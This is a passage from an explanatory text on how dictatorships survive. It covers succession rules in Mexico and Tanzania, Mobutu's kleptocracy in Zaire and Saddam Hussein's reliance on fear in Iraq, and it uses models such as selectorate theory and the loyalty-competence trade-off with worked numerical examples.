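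Meng compares Guinea with Tanzania to show that a ruling party alone does not ensure an orderly succession. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. Guinea's constitution set no clear order of succession, and President Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party and the legislature. Tanzania adopted term limits and made the vice-president the legal successor, and its presidents rarely replaced their vice-presidents. Its founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985, and his party stayed in power.

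Meng argues that rules constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite power of their own. A vice-president or defence minister gains money, followers or troops, and becomes someone others can obviously rally around if the leader breaks his promises. She tested this on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from independence or majority rule to 2010. She used measures that anyone can check, including whether the constitution specifies who takes over and limits the leader's terms, and whether someone holds the posts of vice-president, prime minister and defence minister for a reasonable time.

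According to Wescott's review of the book (2021), regimes with succession rules and stable power-sharing appointments lasted longer, had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to hand over power peacefully. Term limits mattered much less because they don't name an heir. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), a global study by the same author, also concludes that constitutional succession rules are critical. An earlier version, presented at the New Economic School, covered successions from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict peaceful succession. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) likewise finds that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts, because some ambitious people gain more by waiting than by plotting.

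The weak result for term limits is evidence against crediting Mexico's stability to the ban on re-election alone. Mexico had no vice-president, so it lacked the kind of heir that Meng considers most useful. But it had a settled procedure for choosing the next president, and a term limit may do little without one. Both Mexico and Tanzania gave powerful people a reason to wait, Mexico by letting several ministers hope for the presidency and Tanzania by giving one person a legal claim to it.

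### Whether the rules matter or only the power behind them

Perhaps rules of this kind only reflect an existing balance of power. Mexico's generals had troops in 1929, so Calles had to share power with them regardless of the party's statutes. Magaloni and Kricheli (2010) raise a general form of this objection in *Political Order and One-Party Rule*. The conditions that lead a ruler to rely on a party may also help his regime survive, so researchers may credit the party with an effect of those conditions.

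Meng partly concedes the point, since she finds that it is weak leaders who accept constraints. Weak leaders should face more coup attempts, yet those who accepted constraints faced fewer, so this bias should make the effect look smaller than it is. But Sharman estimated coup risk for 2,400 country-years in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If dictators name heirs mainly when they already feel safe, that safety may explain most of the link between heirs and fewer coups. The two findings imply opposite biases, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

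Meng answers the objection with a model in *Accessing the State*. A leader and a rival divide a sum of 1 in each of two rounds. The rival's chance of winning a rebellion varies from round to round between 0 and a maximum of p̄. Fighting leaves only a share σ of the sum, and the winner of a first-round fight takes what is left in both rounds. If the rival's chance today is p₁, he accepts an offer x₁ only if

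x₁ + σ(g + p̄)/2 ≥ 2σp₁.

Here g is the lowest chance of winning that the rival can have in the second round. It is zero unless the leader gives him a real post now. Suppose that σ and p̄ are both 0.9 and that the rival is unusually strong today, with p₁ at 0.85. Rebellion is then worth 1.53 to him. Even if the leader hands over the whole sum this round, the rival's expected total is only about 1.41, because he will probably be weaker next round and the leader will then pay him less. A post that raises g to 0.28 increases that total to about 1.53, so the rival accepts.

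A temporary balance of power can produce a rule that changes the later balance. The rule becomes hard to reverse once the rival has used his post to build support. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) count power-sharing as real only if it shifts enough power that the ruler would suffer for breaking his word. They add that where institutions are weak, a deal can still hold if the challengers have their own armed force. This describes Mexico in 1929 fairly well.

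Mexico's later history supports Meng's answer. By the late 1940s the presidents were civilians and the revolutionary generals no longer had private armies, yet the ban lasted another half-century. The conflict of 1935–36 also suggests that real posts matter, since Calles had the greater reputation but Cárdenas had the authority to replace ministers and commanders, though he still needed the army and the unions to obey him. A rule can preserve a balance of power for a long time, but Boix and Svolik conclude that rulers abandon institutions once power shifts strongly in their favour. China's removal of its presidential term limit in 2018 fits that prediction.

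### How party dictatorships end, and what their stability costs

Parties and legislatures also affect what replaces a dictatorship. In *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, Wright and Escribà-Folch (2011) studied 108 countries from 1946 to 2002, modelling transitions to democracy separately from transitions to a new dictatorship. They also allowed for the possibility that a regime's prospects influence which institutions it has. Legislatures were associated with a lower risk of a new dictatorship, and parties with a higher chance of democracy. They argue that a party can protect the old elite's interests after a transition, so its members have less to fear from free elections. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000 to Vicente Fox of the National Action Party, but three years later it won the largest share of votes for the lower house.

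The number of parties seems to matter more for democratization than whether a ruling party exists. Among regimes that were not personalist, Wright and Escribà-Folch put the chance of democratization at 0.6 percent with no parties, 0.8 percent with one and 3.1 percent with several. The evidence that legislatures stabilize autocracies is less settled, and *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) calls it "limited".

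Magaloni and Kricheli seem to reach the opposite conclusion about parties. In their data for 1950 to 2006, one-party regimes that collapsed were less likely than military ones to become democracies. But they compared kinds of regime, whereas Wright and Escribà-Folch controlled for the kind of regime and compared institutions. Magaloni's earlier figures, for 1950 to 2000, help reconcile the two findings.

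| Type of dictatorship | Survived 10 years | Half had ended by | Became a democracy in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Under 10% | 5 years | 4.6% |
| Ruling party, with opposition in the legislature | About 75% | About 20 years | 1.9% |
| Single party | 95% | About 30 years | 0.7% |

Legal opposition nearly triples a party regime's yearly chance of becoming a democracy, but military regimes still democratize more often. The durations are more reliable as a ranking than as exact lengths. In Magaloni's data, about 5 percent of single-party regimes change type each year. At that rate, half would have changed type after about 14 years.

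Her classification has no personalist category, but Wright and Escribà-Folch's does. In their sample, the average age was 7 years for military regimes, 12 for personalist ones and 20 for party ones. So the same arrangements that stop one man from taking all the power can keep a country under dictatorship for longer. They give ambitious people a reason to work for the regime, and they let it replace a failed or unpopular leader without losing power. Blattman and colleagues found that institutionalized autocracies also grow about as fast as democracies. Poor growth is therefore less likely to bring them down.

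Ordinary Mexicans suffered for this stability. Magaloni describes how ruling parties of this kind make subsidies, housing and irrigation depend on political support, so that poor voters are afraid to stop supporting them even when the government performs badly. The PRI and its predecessors held the presidency for 71 years, more than twice as long as Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic. Trujillo's regime did not outlast his assassination in 1961. When a gunman killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, the PRI's presidential candidate, in March 1994, the party nominated Ernesto Zedillo, who won the election that August and served a full term.

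## Mobutu's Zaire: a narrow coalition and the concentration of wealth

Mexico's ruling party replaced its president every six years, but in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mobutu Sese Seko stayed president for more than 31 years and kept replacing the officials under him. He commanded the army when he seized power in November 1965, five years after independence from Belgium. In 1967 he founded a party, the Popular Movement of the Revolution, which soon became the only legal one, and in 1970 he was the only candidate for president. The party had a political bureau and held congresses, but its leading members owed their positions to him and never came close to removing him.

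### Posts, firms and mines

Zaire's most valuable asset was the copper and cobalt of its south-eastern province, Katanga, which Mobutu renamed Shaba. Two years after taking power, he nationalized the Belgian company that mined them, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which became the state firm Gécamines (AfricaMuseum, *The Mobutu Years*). Gécamines' exports became the government's main source of foreign currency. Mobutu appointed the heads of both Gécamines and the central bank, so he had access to this money with few checks.

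In November 1973 Mobutu announced that Zaireans would take over foreign-owned plantations, shops and small firms. He gave many of the best to politicians, officers and relatives, and kept a large group of plantations for himself. Many of the new owners sold the stock and did not replace it. At the end of 1974 the state took over larger companies as well. The price of copper had also more than halved that year. This fall and the seizures both contributed to the crisis that followed, and the seizures made it much harder to recover from. According to Infoplease's *Congo, Democratic Republic of the*, Mobutu invited the European investors back in 1977, without success.

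The seizures failed as economic policy, but they gave Mobutu thousands of businesses to hand out. A plantation is a private good, a benefit that a ruler can give to a supporter and withhold from everyone else, and he can also take it back.

He treated government posts the same way. Jean Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister when Mobutu had him arrested in 1977. A court sentenced him to death for treason, and he later said his jailers had tortured him. Mobutu pardoned him and made him foreign minister again in 1979, then prime minister in 1980. Nguza fled abroad in 1981, wrote a book denouncing Mobutu and told a committee of the US Congress about the regime's corruption. In 1985 he came home, and the next year Mobutu sent him to Washington as ambassador. Nguza became foreign minister again in 1988 and prime minister again in 1991.

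Nguza's career was extreme, but Mobutu constantly reshuffled his ministers, and other rivals also moved between prison and office. Early in his rule, in June 1966, his government publicly hanged four former ministers for plotting against him. A politician who had fallen from favour therefore risked prison or death by opposing Mobutu, but could hope to return to office by making peace with him.

Rotation also kept ministers from gaining the independent power that Meng attributes to long-serving vice-presidents and defence ministers. Because Mobutu's ministers knew they might soon lose their posts, they had good reason to enrich themselves while in office.

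The state shrank as a result. Reno argues in *Sovereignty and Personal Rule in Zaire* that as the bureaucracy collapsed, Mobutu increasingly ruled by controlling markets, and focused on scattered sites whose resources could earn money and attract powerful allies. On this view, the decay of roads and offices hurt him less than it seems. A working ministry in a distant province would have needed a capable official to run it, and that official might have become a rival.

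### How much he took, and how much Zaire lost

Nobody knows how rich Mobutu was. Newspapers and campaigners have often put his fortune at about $5 billion, but no audit supports that number. The government that replaced him in 1997 accused him of hiding billions of francs in Switzerland, but the Swiss replied that the amount was far smaller, according to Swissinfo. They froze 10 million francs that he and his family had deposited, and in 2001 they auctioned his villa on Lake Geneva for 3.1 million francs.

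Mobutu's family got most of the frozen money back. Stabroek News' *Top Swiss court unblocks Mobutu funds for family* (2009) reports that a Swiss court cleared the way in July 2009 for the release of 7.7 million francs ($7.11 million) to the heirs. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland is forced to unfreeze Mobutu assets* (2009) attributes the failure to reach a settlement to the heirs' inflexibility and a long lack of support from the Congolese authorities.

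That $7 million is about one seven-hundredth of $5 billion. The larger figure could still be true, because the Swiss could freeze only what they could trace to him in their own banks. A Western diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that Mobutu had to use other people as fronts. He also spent heavily on palaces, chartered flights and, above all, other politicians, so he must have taken much more over 31 years than he had left.

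Estimates for the whole country are firmer. Ndikumana and Boyce (1998), in *Congo's Odious Debt*, put capital flight from Zaire by 1990 at $12 billion in real terms, or nearly $18 billion with the interest it would have earned. Economists usually estimate capital flight by adding up the foreign money a country received and subtracting the uses recorded in its accounts. The remainder includes money that honest traders moved abroad to protect it from inflation or seizure, so it can't all be counted as theft, and still less as theft by Mobutu. Over his whole rule, the state ran up a foreign debt of roughly $14 billion. If these figures are roughly right, private wealth held abroad, with interest, had grown larger than the state's foreign debt. Ndikumana and Boyce suggest that later governments might refuse to repay under the doctrine of odious debt, which holds that a people does not owe what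 a despot borrowed against its interests.

Income per head was about $1,280 in 1965, in 2010 dollars, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. It held up until the mid-1970s, then declined for most of the next two decades, and was less than half its 1965 level by the time Mobutu fell. Center for Global Development's *What Year Is It in the Congo?* (2010) gives a fall from about $1,250 in 1960 to $420 in 2010. Those figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who converted currencies differently, so their close match with the World Bank's in the 1960s is partly a coincidence. The 2010 figure also reflects two wars after Mobutu's rule. But over the half-century, life expectancy rose by five years and primary-school enrolment rose from 72 to over 85 percent.

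### Why a small coalition is cheap to keep

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, offers a general explanation for this kind of government. Its selectorate theory describes every political system by two numbers. W is the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone who could in principle join that coalition. In a democracy, W is close to half the voters. In Zaire it was perhaps a few hundred officers, politicians and businessmen, while S was very large, because Mobutu could raise almost anyone to high office.

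The size of W affects what a leader spends money on. Suppose a country of 400,000 people has a budget of $100 million, and its ruler has to make each of his supporters $1,000 better off. He can pay them in cash or fund a health programme that costs $80 million and is worth $1,000 to every resident.

| Supporters he needs | Cost of paying them in cash | Cost of the health programme |
|---|---|---|
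| 100 | $100,000 | $80 million |
| 80,000 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $80 million |

Giving cash to 100 supporters costs one eight-hundredth as much as the health programme. The two cost the same at 80,000 supporters, which is the programme's $80 million cost divided by its $1,000 value to each person, and above that the programme is cheaper. The programme produces $400 million in benefits whichever ruler is in charge. So a ruler with 100 supporters may understand that clinics are a good investment for the country and still not build them.

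The ratio of W to S determines how much the supporters can demand. Suppose that the ruler needs 100 supporters and pays each of them x a year. A challenger tries to win them over. He is desperate, so he can promise them the whole budget B in his first year, or B/W each. Once he is secure he will choose his own 100 from the whole selectorate, and a person who helped him has only a W/S chance of being among them. If people value each year's income at a fraction δ of the year before, a supporter stays loyal as long as

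x / (1 − δ) ≥ B/W + (W/S) × δx / (1 − δ).

The left side is the value of staying loyal for good. On the right are one year of plunder and the uncertain income after it. Solving for x gives the lowest wage that keeps a supporter loyal:

x = (1 − δ)(B/W) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ at 0.9 and the budget still $100 million, the ruler's costs depend heavily on how many people could replace his 100 supporters.

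| Size of selectorate | Chance of a place under the challenger | Yearly pay per supporter | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 91% | $550,000 | $45 million |
| 200 | 50% | $182,000 | $82 million |
| 400,000 | 0.025% | $100,000 | $90 million |

A selectorate of 110 is something like a royal family, whose members will probably keep their palaces whichever cousin is king. They risk little by changing rulers, so the ruler has to pay them well. In the bottom row, almost any supporter who deserts will end up with nothing, so he stays loyal for less than a fifth of what a member of the selectorate of 110 gets. Mobutu's rotation of ministers fits this logic closely, because each reshuffle reminded those still in office how many people were waiting to replace them.

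Selectorate theory explains why Mobutu could buy support cheaply better than it explains how his regime differed from others. The Soviet Communist Party and the PRI also had selectorates much larger than their winning coalitions. They differed from Zaire in that their leading members met, voted and could act together, at least when the parties were run collectively. The theory covers the number of supporters a leader needs but largely leaves out whether they are organized. It is also hard to test. Researchers can't observe the size of a winning coalition directly, so they infer it from features such as competitive elections, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a large coalition from the effect of democracy in general.

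### Why his victims did not unite against him

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) ask why millions of people put up with a ruler who takes their wealth and pays off only a few hundred. In their model, the ruler has almost no base of support. He survives because the groups he robs have to cooperate to remove him, and he can bribe one group whenever the other moves against him.

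A simplified version with invented numbers has two groups, A and B, each of which earns 10 a year.

1. In a normal year the ruler taxes each group by t and keeps the money.
2. Either group may call on the other to help remove him, which takes both of them.
3. If A does so, the ruler makes B an offer before B decides. He will raise A's tax to 6, the most he can collect, and give the proceeds to B, together with his yearly income R from mines and foreign aid. B will pay no tax that year.
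4. If B joins A, the ruler falls and both groups keep everything they earn from then on. If B accepts the offer, he survives and goes back to taxing both groups the next year.

The bribe is worth 6 + R to B, and B pays for it with a tax of t in every later year. If each group values a year's income at three-quarters of the year before, those future taxes are worth 3t today. B therefore accepts the bribe whenever

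6 + R ≥ 3t.

A can work this out too. It expects to pay the punitive tax and get nothing for it, so it never makes the call, and B stays quiet for the same reason. The ruler goes on taxing both groups without ever having to pay the bribe, and to an outsider it would look as if nobody objected to him.

Income from mines and aid makes the ruler much stronger, because it increases the bribe that he can threaten to pay.

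| Yearly income from mines and aid | Highest safe tax on each group | Ruler's total yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 12 | 6 | 24 |

Without outside income, the ruler can take a fifth of what each group earns. With 12 a year from mines and aid, he can take three-fifths and keep the 12 as well. Acemoglu and his co-authors also expect kleptocrats to do better where opposition groups are short-sighted. If the groups in the example were more patient, valuing each year at 0.9 of the one before, the highest safe tax without outside income would fall from 2 to about 0.7.

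In the table, neither group expects to get any of the mineral money after the ruler has gone. If A and B were instead confident of sharing R equally under a new government, removing him would be worth more to them, and the highest safe tax would be 2 − R/3. Mineral income would then weaken the ruler, and at R = 6 he could not safely tax anyone. So mines protect a kleptocrat mainly when people believe that the next ruler would also keep the proceeds, which was a fairly reasonable belief in Zaire. Botswana was also rich in minerals, but the Center for Global Development points out that its president, Seretse Khama, was investing in roads, health and schools while Mobutu was raiding the treasury to charter Concorde.

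Foreign aid fits the table's assumption more easily, because donors can tie it to a particular ruler. The United States did so with Mobutu. According to Foreign Policy in Focus, the CIA recruited him in the late 1950s, and he helped overthrow Patrice Lumumba, the country's first elected prime minister. He remained a US ally against Soviet influence in Africa until the end of the Cold War. Foreign soldiers also defended him. When rebels invaded Shaba from Angola in 1977, France flew in Moroccan troops to stop them, and when they returned in 1978, French and Belgian paratroopers drove them out. Mobutu could therefore survive with an army too weak to fight off an invasion, and that weakness also made the army less dangerous to him.

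Foreign lenders also helped. The World Bank's *Congo, Democratic Republic of*, a 1999 review of aid to the country, blames the political elite under Mobutu for the failure of the state. But it also criticizes the main donors, who were also the main creditors, for financing unviable projects on commercial terms in the early 1970s. Foreign direct investment seems to have a different effect from aid, since dictators whose countries attract more of it are less likely to control military promotions or purge officers. Companies can stay away if they fear seizure, as Mobutu found after 1974, but a government may keep providing aid because it needs an ally.

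Zaire's politics in the early 1990s came close to the model. Protests and foreign pressure made Mobutu legalize other parties in 1990, and his opponents formed an alliance called the Sacred Union. Its leaders included Étienne Tshisekedi, whose followers came mostly from the Kasai region, and Nguza, who came from Shaba. In November 1991 Nguza accepted Mobutu's offer to become prime minister. The next year, after a national conference elected Tshisekedi to replace him, Nguza's supporters in Shaba began attacking people of Kasai origin and driving them out of their homes and their jobs in the mines, and hundreds of thousands fled.

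In the model, the threat alone is enough, but Mobutu had to carry it out, perhaps partly because his opponents doubted he could still afford the bribe. Older resentments also divided them. Kasaians had held many of the better jobs in the mines since colonial times, and people in Shaba had resented them long before Mobutu made his offer to Nguza.

### Personal rule and economic growth

The ruin of Zaire under Mobutu can't by itself show whether personal rule is bad for growth, because copper prices, wars and poor preparation for independence also did damage. Blattman and colleagues studied the question with data on up to 179 countries. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies (those where a party, an army or another body can constrain the leader) and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. One extra percentage point of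 growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise be.

Countries under personal rule may grow slowly for other reasons, so the paper also uses a panel model, which follows the same countries over time:

log income = a × autocracy + b × personalist autocracy + income in the past four years + country effect + year effect.

The country effect controls for permanent features of a country, such as its geography or colonial history, and the year effect controls for events that affected the whole world at once, such as an oil shock. The model includes past income because regimes often change during a slump, and without it the estimated effect of a new ruler might include the effects of a crisis he inherited. The coefficient a is the gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and b is the additional gap between personalist and institutionalized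 autocracies. The estimates of b below show the difference in income per head in the first year after a country changes from one kind of autocracy to the other.

| Measure of personal rule | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi–Sumner score | −0.99% | 0.34 |
| Number of branches with a veto | −0.86% | 0.31 |
| Fixed categories (Geddes and colleagues) | −0.64% | 0.44 |
| Yearly index (Geddes and colleagues) | +0.12% | 0.34 |
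| Polity's constraints on the executive | +0.06% | 0.28 |
| V-Dem's executive dominance | +0.23% | 0.39 |

Researchers normally rule out chance only when an estimate is at least about twice its standard error, and only the top two meet that standard. The first-year effect is small, but it builds up over time because each year's income depends on income in earlier years. The gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies was not statistically significant with any measure.

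The raw averages of 2.31 and 1.37 percent come from the Gandhi–Sumner score, which also produces the largest penalty in the table, so they show the contrast at its strongest. The yearly index shows no sign of a penalty. Because the measures disagree about which dictatorships are personalist, it is hard to know whether the null results mean there is no penalty or come from how personalism is measured. The result for the fixed categories is borderline. Their penalty becomes significant with most of the paper's alternative income series, and when the model includes eight years of past income.

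Still, where the measures show a growth penalty for autocracy, it is in personalist regimes, and none shows a significant penalty in institutionalized autocracies. A cautious reading is that personal rule probably slows growth, though by somewhat less than the raw averages suggest, and that the case against institutionalized autocracy needs grounds other than growth. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, goes further, suggesting that foreign governments should focus on strengthening constraints on rulers rather than simply promoting democratic transitions. Two significant results out of six are thin evidence for that recommendation, and people also want a vote for reasons other than income.

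The paper's evidence on causes partly supports selectorate theory. When the paper measures personal rule by the number of vetoes, personalist autocracies have lower school enrolment and higher child mortality than institutionalized ones, as the theory predicts for rulers with narrow support. When it uses the Gandhi–Sumner score, those differences are too small to distinguish from chance. By this score, personalist autocracies instead have lower private investment, which fits what happened in Zaire after 1973. They are also about 9 percentage points more likely to have riots in a given year, compared with an average of 25 percent.

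A newer paper, *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026), applies a similar method to about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and finds income per head about 20 percent lower in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. Blattman and his co-authors had checked whether hybrid status explained their own result and concluded that personal power mattered instead. The two findings may overlap, since hybrid regimes such as Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Turkey also had very powerful leaders. These results alone don't establish whether hybrid status or personal power does the harm.

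### The money and the allies run out

Mobutu survived two decades of slow growth because he needed revenue for his supporters rather than prosperity for the country. By the 1990s he was losing that revenue too. In 1990, part of a major copper mine at Kamoto caved in after Gécamines had spent too little on maintenance for years. Late in Mobutu's rule, a diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that output in almost all of the main money-making sectors had fallen to about 10 percent of its level five years earlier, and that this had drastically cut his income.

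He lost his foreign support at about the same time. With the Cold War over, the United States had little need for him, and Congress cut off most aid. Belgium suspended its own aid in 1990 after security forces killed students at the university in Lubumbashi. When unpaid soldiers looted Kinshasa, the capital, in September 1991, French and Belgian troops came again, but this time mainly to evacuate foreigners.

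Mobutu printed money to cover the gap. In January 1993 he paid soldiers with a new five-million-zaire banknote. Tshisekedi had declared the note worthless and shopkeepers refused it, so the soldiers looted the city again. Mobutu kept one well-paid force, the Special Presidential Division, which recruited heavily from his own region, while the rest of the army lived by robbing civilians.

An army in that condition could still frighten unarmed opponents, and divide and rule still worked against politicians in Kinshasa, but neither was much use against a neighbouring state. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandans fled into eastern Zaire. Many of the killers were among them and used the refugee camps as bases for raids on Rwanda's new government. In October 1996 Rwanda sent troops across the border alongside a Zairean rebel alliance led by Laurent Kabila, a veteran of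 the revolts of the 1960s. Uganda and Angola also joined the campaign.

Mobutu was in Europe for cancer treatment when the war began. Hodder Education Magazines' *Mobutu and the troubled heart of Africa* describes how his army, after years of irregular pay, ran away from the rebels. The rebels crossed a country the size of western Europe in seven months. Mobutu fled Kinshasa on May 16, 1997, and the rebels took it the next day. He died in Morocco that September.

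Kabila banned party activity and ruled by decree. In 1998 he ordered Rwandan and Ugandan troops to leave, and the two countries backed a new rebellion against him. The war that followed drew in eight African armies and caused an estimated 3.9 million deaths. A bodyguard shot Kabila in January 2001, and within days his inner circle chose his son Joseph, then 29, to succeed him.

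## Saddam Hussein's Iraq: flattery, fear and bad information

Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003, relied much more on fear than Mobutu did, who kept his officials weak by moving them from post to post. Fear helped Saddam survive two disastrous wars, an uprising in most of Iraq's provinces and more than a decade of sanctions, but it also meant that few people dared to tell him what was going wrong.

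Historians know an unusual amount about Saddam's private meetings because US forces captured millions of pages of Iraqi records and thousands of hours of recordings in 2003. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study for the US military, combined some of this material with interviews of Saddam's ministers and generals. The interviewees had just lost a war, so they had good reason to blame Saddam, his dead sons or one another. Saddam's secretary said Saddam knew little about the army's weaknesses, while others accused the secretary of helping to deceive Saddam. The recordings and documents are better evidence because the people who made them did not expect Americans to study them.

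### Bad news before three wars

Saddam had been the second most powerful man in the ruling Ba'ath Party for about a decade when he became president in July 1979. Within days he called the party's leaders to a meeting and smoked a cigar while his aides announced they had discovered a plot. They named 66 senior members one at a time, and each had to leave the hall. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam had all 66 executed. Other histories put the executions at about 22 and say most of the rest went to prison. One source said the men who replaced the victims formed the firing squads.

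Fourteen months later, Iraq invaded Iran. Saddam made the decision at a holiday resort without consulting his advisers. The revolution of 1979 had thrown Iran's army into disorder, and he expected a short war, but it lasted eight years. In 1982, when Iraq was doing badly, he asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. A relative of the minister later said that Saddam had the minister taken away at once and that the minister's wife received his dismembered body the next day. Iraqi officials said he was executed for importing a medicine that killed patients. The other ministers insisted that Saddam stay.

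Saddam consulted only his son-in-law before invading Kuwait in August 1990. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, had no part in the decision. He then wrote two reports warning that war with the United States was inevitable and that Iraq would lose it. When al-Khazraji presented them in September, Saddam angrily ended the meeting before he had finished, and later dismissed him. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared to propose a withdrawal before the American deadline of January 15, 1991.

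Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard officer, tried again at a military conference in December 1995, arguing that American aircraft could destroy any large Iraqi unit and that Iraq should therefore prepare its army for guerrilla war. Saddam called him a mental hostage of American thinking. According to Hamdani, other speakers who had planned to make similar points changed their talks. Two days later, the air force replaced its forecast that it would be finished by the end of 1996 with a forecast that it would grow stronger. Hamdani was only humiliated in public, and he later commanded a Republican Guard corps, but the humiliation was enough to make the others lie.

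By 2002, false reports were routine. Weapons developers promised devices they knew they could not build, and faked plans when Saddam asked about progress. A group of Republican Guard commanders resolved to tell him how unprepared their troops were, but his secretary told them before the meeting, "You must make him happy," and they lied again. Advisers also claimed that seven million people had joined a militia called the Al-Quds Army, when the true number was probably closer to 500,000. In March 2003 a military adviser went to inspect 30,000 of them and found fewer than one in ten at their posts.

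Saddam's worst misjudgement was his belief that US troops would never march on Baghdad, and lies from his subordinates only partly explain it. He expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion. He also thought Americans would not accept heavy casualties, a view he based on public events such as the US withdrawal from Somalia. In 1990 he had told his intelligence services not to offer him analysis of the United States because "that is my specialty". He added that he had assessed the Iranians the same way, through some deduction, some invention and no hard evidence.

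False reports did more damage once the fighting started. On March 30, 2003, when US tanks were a hundred miles from Baghdad, Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma in 1998. As Blattman and colleagues summarize it, people censor themselves for fear of reprisal, and the ruler loses information that he needs to survive. Threatening to punish liars doesn't solve the problem, because people lie out of fear of being punished.

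Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a ruler's plans are bad and that his adviser always approves the good ones. If the adviser objects to nine in ten bad plans, a plan he approves has a 91 percent chance of being good. If fear makes him object to only half of them, the chance falls to 67 percent. If he never objects, it is 50 percent, the same as before the ruler asked him. More advisers help only if some of them are willing to object. If four advisers each independently object to half the bad plans, a plan that all four approve has a 94 percent chance of being good.

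Fear also makes loyalty hard to judge. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* describes a study of East German officials. Those who had done compulsory military service, which included political indoctrination, later rose higher in the state hierarchy than those who had not. But other patterns in the data suggest that their service had taught them to fake loyalty rather than made them believers.

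A dictator can try to get round this dilemma by checking the same fact through several channels, but this may not help if the person who reports the result has a reason to hide it. In 2000 Saddam learned that about 70 military vehicles were out of action, and he told his son Qusay to have them repaired. Republican Guard mechanics received money for the repairs but only cleaned and painted the vehicles. Qusay's first inspector saw two neat rows of vehicles that looked new. During a second inspection, the staff asked drivers to move the vehicles across the yard, and none of them would start. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles worked, so he ordered that nobody tell Saddam what the second inspection had found.

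### The dictator and his vizier

Saddam could have surrounded himself with more capable people, who might at least have noticed more of what was wrong, but able subordinates are more dangerous to a dictator than weak ones. In 2011 the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this loyalty-competence trade-off with a model of a dictator and his vizier, or chief adviser. In their model, an able vizier is better at judging threats to the ruler, but the same skill helps him judge when to join the ruler's enemies.

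In a simplified version, a challenger is strong with probability s. The adviser can't observe this directly, but he sees a sign of the challenger's strength that is right with probability a. If the sign indicates a strong challenger, the probability that he really is strong is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an adviser gains 50 by joining a strong challenger and loses 100 by joining a weak one, who will lose. Betrayal is then worthwhile only if the adviser is more than two-thirds sure that the challenger is strong. An able adviser reads the signs correctly 95 percent of the time, and a mediocre one 70 percent.

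| Chance that the challenger is strong | How sure the able adviser is after a sign of strength | How sure the mediocre adviser is | Who would betray the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 11% | Neither |
| 20% | 83% | 37% | Only the able one |
| 50% | 95% | 70% | Both |

When strong challengers are rare, the ruler can safely employ even an able adviser, who can't be sure enough to risk betraying him. When 20 percent of challengers are strong, only a mediocre adviser is safe. At 50 percent, even a mediocre adviser is dangerous.

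The ruler's choice also depends on how much he would lose if he lost power. In the middle row, the able adviser successfully betrays the ruler 19 percent of the time. If his better advice is worth 30 to the ruler, he is worth hiring as long as the ruler's loss from losing power would be less than about 158. A ruler who could retire on a pension, as Khrushchev did, might put that loss at 100 and hire him. A ruler who has killed thousands of people and expects their relatives to kill him might put it at 300, and would choose the mediocre man.

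Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, present a theory of how rulers come to make disastrous decisions. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence. He then makes worse decisions, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop them. This fits Saddam's later years fairly well. By the 1990s he had made so many enemies that he could hardly retire, and he gave important commands to relatives and long-standing loyalists.

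Another reason to avoid able people is that a new ruler would probably want them too. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how much loyalty to show, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. A skilled official who expects to keep his job under any successor has less reason to take risks for the present ruler. He may do nothing when the ruler is in danger, even if he has no part in a plot.

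R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev object that a ruler should always want skilled guardians, can protect himself by limiting their resources, and hires incompetent ones only by mistake. Saddam did restrict his better troops. He kept even the Republican Guard out of Baghdad and denied the army maps of the city. These restrictions reduced the risk of a coup but left his troops unprepared to defend the capital.

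### Who gets the job

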